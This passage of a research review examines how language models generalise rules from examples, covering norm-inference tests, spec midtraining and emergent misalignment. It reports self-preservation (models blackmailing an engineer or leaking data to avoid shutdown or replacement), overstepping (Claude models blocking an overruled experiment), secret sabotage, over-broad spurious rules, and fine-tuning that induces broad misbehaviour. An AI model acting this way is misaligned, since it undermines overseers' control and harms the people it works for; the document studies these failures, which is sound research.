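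A stronger model copied much less in *NormGym*. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still followed six of the norms perfectly. It did worse on the two norms that forbade a door, and for one of them it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way. Choosing norms that the model already found easy probably made the result look better. Still, indiscriminate copying doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of language models. But even a strong model may find the norm and add spurious rules to it, as Claude Opus 5's statements suggest.

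### Missing a rule and misjudging its scope

A newcomer that never notices a norm can get the same score as one that notices it but gets its scope wrong. Suppose the norm is that no one may leave the café through the bottom door. In the tests, the newcomer sits near that door, can choose any of three exits, and belongs to a different social group in each episode.

| What the newcomer concludes | Error | Joint success |
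|---|---|---|
| There is no norm about doors | Misses the rule | No |
| Agents in orange may not use the bottom door | Too narrow | Only when its own shirt is orange |
| Nobody may use the bottom door | None | Yes |
| Everyone must use the left door | Too broad | Yes |
| Nobody may use any door | Much too broad | No, because it never leaves |

Joint success therefore penalises inferring too narrow a norm, but usually doesn't penalise inferring one that is too broad unless that stops the newcomer from finishing its errands. Claude Opus 5's score of 55.3% doesn't measure how often it avoided doors it could have used. Measuring that would require a test that rewards something the norm permits but an overcautious newcomer would avoid, such as taking a much shorter route through the right-hand door.

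The errors also call for different remedies. A model that misses a norm may only need to be told that one exists or shown some candidates. A model that finds the norm but applies it too broadly needs examples of permitted acts near the boundary. It also has to use those examples, which GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do 173 times. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) offers a way to score the two errors separately. It breaks a concept into parts and records which ones a model recovers, misses or wrongly adds, instead of checking only whether its answers are right.

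Neither *NormGym* nor *Reading the Room* directly tests whether models infer narrow prohibitions from violations and broad ones from compliant examples, because their newcomers could learn from both kinds of evidence. Researchers could test this by showing one newcomer only violations that drew sanctions and another only compliant acts, then asking both about acts that neither had seen. They could test the fifth prediction, about stated reasons, in the same café by adding a notice that the bottom door sets off an alarm.

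## Training models on examples of good conduct

The newcomers in the café and the debate inferred norms from their input, without any change to their weights. Developers usually want a constraint to last, so they fine-tune the model on demonstrations of good conduct. These demonstrations leave the same doubt as the father taking off his hat in church, because a good answer doesn't show which of its features made it good. Two studies from May 2026, one from Anthropic and the other mainly from researchers on its fellowship programme, tested whether explanations can settle that doubt.

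### Two reasons for preferring cream cheese

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage of training, called midtraining, between pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations. In this stage, the model learns from machine-written documents that discuss its model spec, the developer's description of how the model should behave.

In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for things associated with America. They midtrained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec, and then fine-tuned both on identical chat transcripts that expressed the cheese preferences.

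The two copies then differed on subjects the transcripts never mentioned. The copy with the affordability explanation preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The copy with the American explanation endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

This is the cleanest test so far of the fifth prediction, that stated reasons determine which hypothesis a learner adopts when several fit the examples equally well. If the preferred cheeses are both cheaper and more American than the rejected ones, more examples of the same kind can't show which property matters. Both copies saw the same examples, so the difference between them must come from the documents.

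However, the documents may have changed the models' preferences directly, rather than by explaining the examples. A model trained on thousands of documents about an AI that values affordability might come to favour cheap things without ever seeing the cheese transcripts. Li and colleagues tested this with models that had the midtraining but not the transcripts, and these generalized less well than models that had both.

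Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, turned this check into a formula. Let T(m, f) be how often a model shows the trait, where m is 1 if it had the midtraining and f is 1 if it had the cheese transcripts, and each is 0 otherwise. The effect of combining them is

T(1, 1) − T(0, 1) − T(1, 0) + T(0, 0)

Suppose a model favours cheap things 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 40% after training on the transcripts alone and 50% after training on the documents alone. If training on both gives 50%, the combined effect is zero, because the documents alone account for the increase. If it gives 65%, the combined effect is 15 percentage points, which suggests that the documents changed what the model learned from the transcripts.

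Baines and colleagues, most of whom work at the organisation Arcadia Impact, repeated the experiment on six models and found the following combined effects.

| Model | Affordability (percentage points) | Pro-American views (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

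Six of the twelve effects were clearly above zero, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The average effect was about 6 points. So a stated reason seems to change what models learn from examples, but the effect is small and varies unpredictably between models. Even in Llama, the model family Li and colleagues used, the effect appeared for only one of the two reasons. The replication was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code was unavailable. It also trained each model only once, whereas the original used four training runs.

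### An email assistant about to be replaced

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on a safety problem. In their test, the model works as a company's email assistant and discovers that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The demonstrations, by contrast, were conversations in which the model answered a single message in keeping with its spec.

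The comparison method used such demonstrations, including the model's written reasoning, but no midtraining. Baines and colleagues later measured the models Li and colleagues released and found similar rates of harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, re-measured | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
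| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Baines and colleagues also retrained some of the models themselves and got similar results, so the effect on Qwen2.5 is reliable. For Qwen3, the demonstrations alone produced most of the effect, and the documents added 3 to 7 points.

The advantage of midtraining can also disappear with much more fine-tuning. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models with midtraining needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same rate of harmful action. But with the largest sets of demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3's rate was close to zero with or without midtraining. Perhaps enough demonstrations make the explanation unnecessary, as they would for a Bayesian learner if they were varied enough to rule out the wrong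 rules. Or the test may have become too easy to show any remaining difference.

### When a few examples contradict the documents

Real training data contains mistakes, so Baines and colleagues tested what happens when some demonstrations conflict with the midtraining. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter of fair allocation, and another described AIs that choose the cheapest crew. The model then learned from 8,192 demonstrations in which both policies led to the same choice.

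In new cases where the policies disagreed, the model with the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, showed an AI choosing the cheapest crew against the charter. The profit-seeking model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 46% when 2% of its demonstrations followed the charter.

Baines and colleagues call this brittle, and for a developer it is, but a Bayesian learner would do much the same. The other 8,028 demonstrations fit both policies, so they are no evidence about which one to follow. Only the 164 conflicting demonstrations bear on that question, and they all support the same policy. A learner that stuck to the charter would have to give the documents more weight than 164 consistent demonstrations.

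After training on the conflicting examples, the model retained what it had learned about the charter. In ordinary conversation, it discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that still followed it. A developer who only asked the model about its rules would not have noticed the change in its behavior.

The benefit of midtraining held up somewhat better on the email test. When 2% of the demonstrations went against the spec, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful action rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining, compared with 65% without it. The documents still helped a good deal but didn't cancel out the bad examples.

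### Reasons or more rules

Claude's constitution predicts that well-understood rules will generalize better than unexplained ones. Li and colleagues tested this with three specs built on the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The explanations and the subrules were about equally long, and each spec came with the same amount of training data.

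Both additions reduced harmful actions in the email test. Li and colleagues also checked the models' reasoning for signs of "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful. Explanations reduced this misuse more than subrules did.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
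| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

A subrule settles a few more cases, much as another labelled example would, while an explanation also applies to cases that nobody listed. Policy misuse is a failure of scope, since the model's reasoning keeps the rule but excludes the case at hand. An explanation of the rule's purpose should make this less likely. But the figures are based on what the models wrote, and Nunes and colleagues found that models' written reasoning seldom mentioned a rule's purpose even when the purpose affected their verdicts. A fall in policy misuse may therefore partly reflect a change in how models write about rules.

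A later study, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), found no such benefit. It trained the model gpt-oss-20b on three versions of the same five rules. One version gave no reasons, another said the rules were binding because the model's constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from a value. The three resulting models behaved much alike. After further training that rewarded breaking the rules, they also argued at similar rates that a rule did not apply.

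The value in the third version was loyalty to American interests. For example, the rule against helping people cause harm rested on the claim that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. This is a strange reason not to harm people, and few readers would have guessed it from the rule. Flanagan and colleagues found that people, too, give less weight to a purpose they wouldn't have thought of themselves. So the study doesn't show that good reasons are useless. How much reasons help is still unclear, because the study used only one model, trained once on each version, and Li and colleagues tested only two models.

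### Rules that the model only reads about

A developer can't demonstrate every rule, but might hope that a model trained on demonstrations of some of a document's rules will also follow the rest. The trading charter had seven clauses that could determine which crew to choose. Baines and colleagues described all seven in the documents but demonstrated only five during fine-tuning.

The models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, whether or not they had been given documents about the charter. The documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one, Gemma 3. Some of that gain came from worked examples in the documents, because the gain shrank when the researchers replaced the examples with general descriptions.

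In a second experiment, Baines and colleagues invented "Python 4", a version of Python with eight odd rules, and wrote documents describing it. They then demonstrated four of the rules in code. Surprisingly, as the models saw more demonstrations, they followed the other four rules less. In the largest model, use of the undemonstrated rules fell from about 75% to 50%, while use of the demonstrated ones rose from 76% to 91%.

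This seems to fit the second prediction, that compliant examples yield broad prohibitions. If hundreds of correct programs never use a feature, a learner might infer that the language doesn't have it. The models may also have reverted to the ordinary Python they learned in pretraining, since fine-tuning strengthened only four of the new habits. Fine-tuning a third set of models on the same number of ordinary Python programs that avoid the same features might help distinguish the two explanations.

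### From conversation to action

A rule against revealing patient records should cover sending them to someone as well as quoting them in a chat. Many models now have tools, which are commands for doing things like searching a database, sending an email or changing a file. A model that has learned a rule only from conversations may not apply it when using tools.

In simulated tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic attributed this to the models' harmlessness training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the data for that training consisted of chats without tools. Such training had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but it left a gap when the models acted through tools.

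They tested the diagnosis by adding descriptions of tools to some of the chats used in reinforcement learning. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. The model still improved slightly but significantly faster on the blackmail test and similar ones, which suggests that its restraint had depended partly on the conversation looking like an ordinary chat. But the researchers made the opening instructions more varied at the same time, so the tool descriptions may explain only part of the improvement.

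Outside researchers have found a similar gap. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models simulated tools in fields such as medicine and finance, and made manipulative requests for forbidden actions. Every model sometimes refused in words but carried out the action anyway. When the instructions told the models to check that an action was authorised, this still happened in 219 of the manipulative trials, or about 5%.

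Cartagena and Teixeira judged whether a model "refused" only from its last message, after all the tool calls. A model that opened the patient records and then declined to share them would therefore count as refusing in words while breaking the rule. Such a model may have identified the problem only after opening the records, rather than applied the rule to words and not to actions.

Two other papers compared chat and tool use more directly. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models refused prompts when they had no tools but committed many violations when given the same prompts with tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), models using tools went ahead with up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. The internal signal associated with refusing was weaker in four of the five models when they were choosing an action. Restoring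 the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe actions in four of the five, so a weak signal can't fully explain them.

Some restraint carries over from text to tool use. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, asked models either to summarise a web page or to use the same page for something harmful. Seven openly available models fetched the page for at least 95% of the harmless requests, but for 8% to 90% of the harmful ones. Three commercial models fetched it for 93% to 99% of the harmless requests and 21% to 44% of the harmful ones. The researchers then trained some of the open models to refuse harmful requests in plain text. This reduced, but didn't eliminate, harmful fetching in the models that still used the tool for harmless requests.

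Constraints learned in chat carry over partially to tool use, to a degree that depends on the model. A simple possible explanation is that training made words of refusal more likely and had less effect on commands, which are a different kind of output. The size principle also seems to predict partial transfer, since a learner who has seen refusals only in conversation might infer a rule about conversation. But fine-tuning usually scores only the answers, not the requests, so the absence of tools from the requests is not evidence for the narrower rule.

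Training with tools works better. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes four models that had already received safety training but scored poorly on safety when they had to act. Further safety training in that setting made them much safer, and 84% of the improvement remained after later training to be helpful.

### Ten thousand resisted temptations

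Kutasov and colleagues first tried training the model on situations like those in the test. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They then selected about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these examples reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The rate was an average over three tests, which gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

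They then generated new answers by giving the AI additional instructions to think carefully about its role, be open and respect established rules, and they removed these instructions before training. The AI still resisted the temptation in every example, but it more often discussed why giving in would be wrong. Training on these answers cut misconduct to about 3%.

Another dataset consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. For instance, a security engineer at a power company asked whether to let automated systems act with less human approval. The AI itself faced no temptation and used no tools. Yet 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI resisted temptation with good reasons.

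| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisted temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisted temptations with better reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, scaled up | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the users' questions | – | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the AI's answers | – | 19% |

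The last two rows are ablations, experiments that remove one step to see how much it mattered. Claude had drafted the questions and answers, then revised both. Skipping the revision of the questions made no clear difference, but skipping the revision of the answers, in which Claude brought each one closer to its constitution, removed nearly all of the benefit. So training on advice about ethical dilemmas wasn't enough by itself.

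Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated assessment that looks for many kinds of misconduct, most of them unlike the three tests. The model trained on advice did best on the assessment's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Training on resisted temptations had reduced misconduct on the tests but not in this wider assessment. The same pattern appears in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on scenarios resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

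The advice result is the benign counterpart of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example produces broad bad behaviour.

### Narrow rules, old habits or better data

One explanation is that the model inferred a narrow rule because the examples were too similar. This fits the wider assessment, where training on resisted temptations didn't help, and the experiment with unused tools, where more varied examples improved the results. It also fits the third prediction, that varied examples widen a rule's scope. But it doesn't explain why training on 10,000 examples of resisted temptation helped so little on the test itself. The test scenarios closely resembled the training examples, so even a narrow rule should have covered them.

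Perhaps the model learned the wrong rule instead. In one of the published examples without the additional instructions, an AI that assesses damaged ships declines a chance to sabotage a rival, saying that it must put safety above speed. A model could learn from this to care about ships' safety, or to get on with its task, and neither lesson would stop it from blackmailing an engineer. An answer that discusses honesty and respect for rules can be interpreted in fewer ways, which is how reasons should work according to the fifth prediction.

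Kutasov and colleagues favour another explanation for the original failures, that the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation. Claude may have treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story, and in many such stories the AI behaves badly. In line with this, misconduct was much more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

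The researchers tried to change these expectations directly by training models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. In the best case, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement also survived later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. We would expect this if the model's expectations about AIs act as a prior, because changing the prior changes behaviour wherever the demonstrations provide little evidence.

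The remaining possibility is that the data improved in many ways at once. Rewriting an answer to fit the constitution may add reasons, but it can also remove bad advice, make the tone more consistent and bring in other values. The ablation shows that the rewriting mattered, but not which of these changes did. The title *Teaching Claude Why* emphasizes reasons, and the rise in ethical discussion when the additional instructions were present supports that emphasis. A more decisive test would be to delete only the sentences that give reasons from the rewritten answers and train another model on the rest.

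These explanations are compatible, and each seems to account for something the others don't. Narrow rules explain the poor results outside the tests, and habits from pretraining explain why the AI's name and the stories matter. Because the scenarios were of the same kind, the gap between 15% and 3% must come from the answers, most plausibly from the reasons they give.

None of the explanations yet lets a developer predict how far a lesson will generalize. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, fine-tuned models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Claude's constitution, and measured how each changed the model's adherence to 66. The similarity of two values' descriptions barely predicted how much training on one changed adherence to the other, with a correlation of 0.05. It should have been a good predictor if models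 generalized according to what the values mean in words. The similarity of the models' internal activity when they applied the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, but still left most of the variation unexplained.

### Who has repeated the results

Anthropic ran the *Teaching Claude Why* experiments on its own models, using its own tests and training data. It has a commercial interest in showing that its methods work, and nobody outside the company can retrain Claude Sonnet 4 to check. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other companies might get different results. *Model Spec Midtraining* is easier to check because it used openly available models, which let Baines and colleagues repeat parts of it.

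The closest thing to a replication of the advice result comes from Google DeepMind. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on similar advice conversations, then testing it in four unfamiliar settings, two of which involved tools. The model improved in all four, with gains ranging from mild to significant. Midtraining on documents helped in most of these settings, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities.

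The team also found that such tests can mislead. Its advice data contained no tool use, and training on it sometimes made the model worse at using tools, so a model could avoid blackmail only because it failed to send the email. Kutasov and colleagues' advice data was also mostly ordinary conversation. But in a published sample, their model lists its options, including blackmail, and rejects blackmail as manipulative, so its better conduct there did not come from incompetence.

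The Google team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote an early data set of examples in which it did. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but together they fitted "always ask" as well as "ask when the request is unclear", because none showed the model answering a clear question directly.

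OpenAI had less success with stories about AIs. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes midtraining one copy of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on documents about AIs that behave badly. The copies differed on questions closely related to the documents. After training in reasoning, they hardly differed on average in more realistic conversations or in tasks that involved taking actions, and on some tests the copy trained on the bad examples behaved better.

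This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's results. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so no demonstrations of good conduct followed the stories, and the later training covered mathematics, coding and reasoning rather than harmlessness. Li and colleagues had found that documents without demonstrations had far less effect than the two together. Baines and colleagues also found that much of the effect of midtraining disappeared when they replaced demonstrations with reinforcement learning. Without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by only 8 percentage points after reinforcement learning, compared with 34 after demonstrations.

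Anthropic's newer models still misbehave in some tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in a fictional AI laboratory whose staff had overruled the model's objections to an experiment. None of the five Claude models in the comparison secretly sabotaged the work, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs. But each Claude model blocked or altered the experiment without permission, and told the team, in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs. The Claude models had apparently learned not to deceive the people they worked for, but had not reliably learned to leave the decision to them. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would make models fail, using Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in particular, so these rates don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use.

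## Training models on examples of bad conduct

When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on good advice, its conduct improved in situations the advice didn't cover. Bad examples can have an equally wide effect. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code also made it misbehave on questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

### Six thousand flawed programs

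Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied in answer to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice.

Most of the model's answers were still normal. The original study found bad answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance, according to Nadaf (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers had selected the eight questions for the interesting behaviour they drew from the model, so 6% is probably the fairer figure.

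Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets.

| Training data | What the user asks for | What the answer contains | Misbehaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Working code | Flawed code, without a warning | Yes |
| Secure | Working code | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security | The same flawed code | Almost none |

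The code itself cannot be the cause, because the answers in the last row were identical to those in the first. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request for teaching material explains the flawed answer, so there is no need to assume bad intentions.

A Bayesian learner would treat the two datasets differently for this reason. Suppose she starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the answers came from a helpful programmer rather than a malicious one. If a helpful programmer leaves an unmentioned flaw in one answer in twenty, and a malicious one in every second answer, each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 10. After three flawed answers her odds are even, and after six they are 1,000 to 1 for malice. But both programmers would supply flawed code to a teacher who asked for it, so even 6,000 such answers would leave her odds at 1,000 to 1 for the helpful programmer.

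Giving a reason for flawed code can limit how broadly a model generalizes from it. Without a reason, the code is evidence about its author's motives, which affect conduct on every topic.

The calculation leaves out a programmer who is careless about security but otherwise decent. This programmer could produce the same 6,000 answers as the malicious one. Because fine-tuning usually scores only the answers, the examples can't favour the narrower explanation. The inferred reason explains why the teaching request prevents the effect, but not why a model trained without it becomes malicious rather than careless.

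### A reason or just a cue

Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the educational data again and tested them more thoroughly. GPT-4.1 gave almost no bad answers to ordinary questions. When the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. The note had little effect on GPT-4o, whose rate was 0.3%.

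In a smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, the control failed altogether. Nadaf found that the model gave bad answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure data and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational data. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards bad answers with the insecure data than with the educational data, but the difference was only about 7% of the push the two datasets shared.

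Developers use a similar idea in inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad answers expected. Training GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" suppresses most of the resulting broad misbehavior in ordinary use. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the misbehavior came back when the trained model was given harmless instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

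Another of their experiments makes it doubtful that the model treats such an instruction as a reason. The training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, for instance that the speaker's favourite composer was Wagner. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when asked a question in the same format as those 90. The researchers then trained ten models under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the claim almost disappeared without any instruction but appeared nearly every time under the training instruction. It also appeared at substantial rates when the models were told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

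A learner that had understood the instruction as an explanation would not respond this way to the opposite instruction. These models seem to have tied the behaviour to the instruction's wording. The results varied a lot between models, though. With a different inoculation instruction, only very similar wording brought the behaviour back.

Models can also learn the limits of a behavior from contrasting examples. Dubiński and colleagues wrote recipes in which fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. After training on a mixture with 20% poisoned fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no bad answers to the usual questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored "on a fishing trip" and 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

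This model learned from the safe recipes to confine its bad conduct to settings involving the sea. Within those settings, it still generalized from poisoning recipes to other kinds of harm.

### How common the effect is

Many kinds of data besides flawed code can have this effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics or science. Every set led to broad misbehaviour, and subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than cartoonish ones.

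These OpenAI researchers got the same result with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward conveys far less information than a written answer, so they take the result as a sign that broad misbehaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

The insecure-code result is harder to reproduce outside OpenAI's models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 openly available models, training each twice. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B showed the effect both times. Three more showed it once. Across all 13 models, larger models tended to show a larger effect (a correlation of 0.67).

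The misbehaviour also appeared late in training. At the last checkpoint before it became detectable, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so a developer could often have avoided the problem by stopping early.

Training on reckless medical advice, however, made all 12 models misbehave. The misbehavior appeared early in training, so stopping soon enough to avoid it meant the models learned much less of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein note that their test questions, many of them about harm and safety, are closer to medical advice than to code. Some of the misbehavior may therefore be ordinary learning of the task.

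In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) published a benchmark that deals with this overlap by leaving out questions on the topic of the training data. It has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The team trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured the rise in misbehaviour as a fraction of the largest rise possible. For example, a model that deceived in 50% of its answers before training and 75% afterwards would score 0.5 on deception.

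| Model | Billions of weights | Average over all eight kinds | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Size doesn't predict the scores here. This may not contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because none of these models has more than 70 billion weights, and the two that consistently showed the effect in the earlier study both had more than 200 billion. The studies agree about insecure code in smaller models. Averaged over the eight models here, it produced no bad answers to the original eight questions. The highest and lowest scores in the table need caution. Ministral lost some general ability in training, which can look like misbehaviour, and the method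 of fine-tuning may have had little influence on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual design.

The benchmark's main finding is that models misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models that scored the same on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models' scores on at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.2. Training on insecure code produced a score of zero on the original questions but still raised the discrimination score by 0.18.

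### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Anna Soligo and colleagues gave one answer in the title of a 2026 paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarises that paper's argument that the broad solution is more stable than a task-specific one, fits the training data better and draws on something more influential in the pretraining text. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to learn both to give bad advice and to confine it to medicine, while a model that gives bad advice about everything only has to learn the first.

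Unlike a Bayesian learner, gradient descent doesn't weigh rules by size, so it can end up with one much broader than the examples require.

A model can learn bad conduct in one area without behaving badly elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues achieved this by adding a penalty for changing the model's other behaviour, as Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce this result easily. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time. No schedule clearly improved behaviour elsewhere for the same fit to the training data. They tested only one model and one dataset, so other changes might work better.

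The late onset in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments complicates the argument. If the broad solution were just easier to reach, the misbehaviour should have appeared before the models mastered the task, or along with it. Their results fit better if models first learn something fairly narrow and then, as training goes on, drift towards the broad solution because it is more stable. Consistent with this, cutting the size of GPT-4o's training steps to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misbehaviour while keeping 98% of the coding performance.

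Another explanation is that the training brings out a character the model had already learned. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns of internal activity that had become stronger in their misaligned models. Strengthening one of them, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some of the reasoning models also wrote about playing a "bad boy" persona.

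Nadaf tested this idea by looking for the character in Qwen2.5-14B before it was trained on any examples of bad conduct. The model was given the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's internal activity had to reflect who seemed to be speaking. That difference was similar across four unrelated topics, including code.

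Nadaf then removed this component from the model's activity throughout training on bad advice.

| Model | Bad answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Trained on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with a random component removed during training | 27.5% |
| The same, with the character component removed during training | 0.0% |
| Never trained on bad advice, with the character component added | up to 45.4% |

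The drop to zero is less informative than it looks, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn, so it had no narrow lesson to generalize. The last row is better evidence because it shows that the component can produce broad misbehaviour without any bad examples. Removing the component from a model that had already had the bad training eliminated only about a third of the misbehaviour, so something else must contribute. All these results come from one fairly small model.

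In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a general evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each test question was to the training data. After training, the models misbehaved less on questions further from the data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the bad content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misbehaviour by about half on average.

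They argue that a model with an evil character should misbehave regardless of distance. As a comparison, they told untrained models to be evil, and the average correlation between distance and misbehavior was −0.08. But the correlation was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, and the Olmo figure is almost the same as the −0.65 after training on insecure code. So in Olmo, at least, we can't use a decline with distance to tell the effect of training from an evil character.

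Their other evidence is stronger. They identified the component associated with misbehaviour in one copy of Olmo trained on insecure code, and removed it from another copy trained on bad medical advice. If both copies had acquired the same character, this should have reduced the second copy's bad answers, but they rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

The explanations may be compatible if a model can learn when to act out a character. Dubiński and colleagues interpret results like those for the fish recipes this way, where the model behaved normally until something related to the sea came up. The character would come from pretraining, and whether it appears would depend on how similar a question is to the training data. But one general character can't easily account for the different kinds of misbehaviour that Domingues and colleagues found.

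### The same amount of bad data on more topics

The third prediction is that varied examples widen a rule's scope. Someone who gives bad advice about money may just be bad with money, but someone who also gives bad advice about medicine, sport and code is probably reckless in general. If models reason similarly, the same amount of bad data should have a wider effect when it covers more topics.

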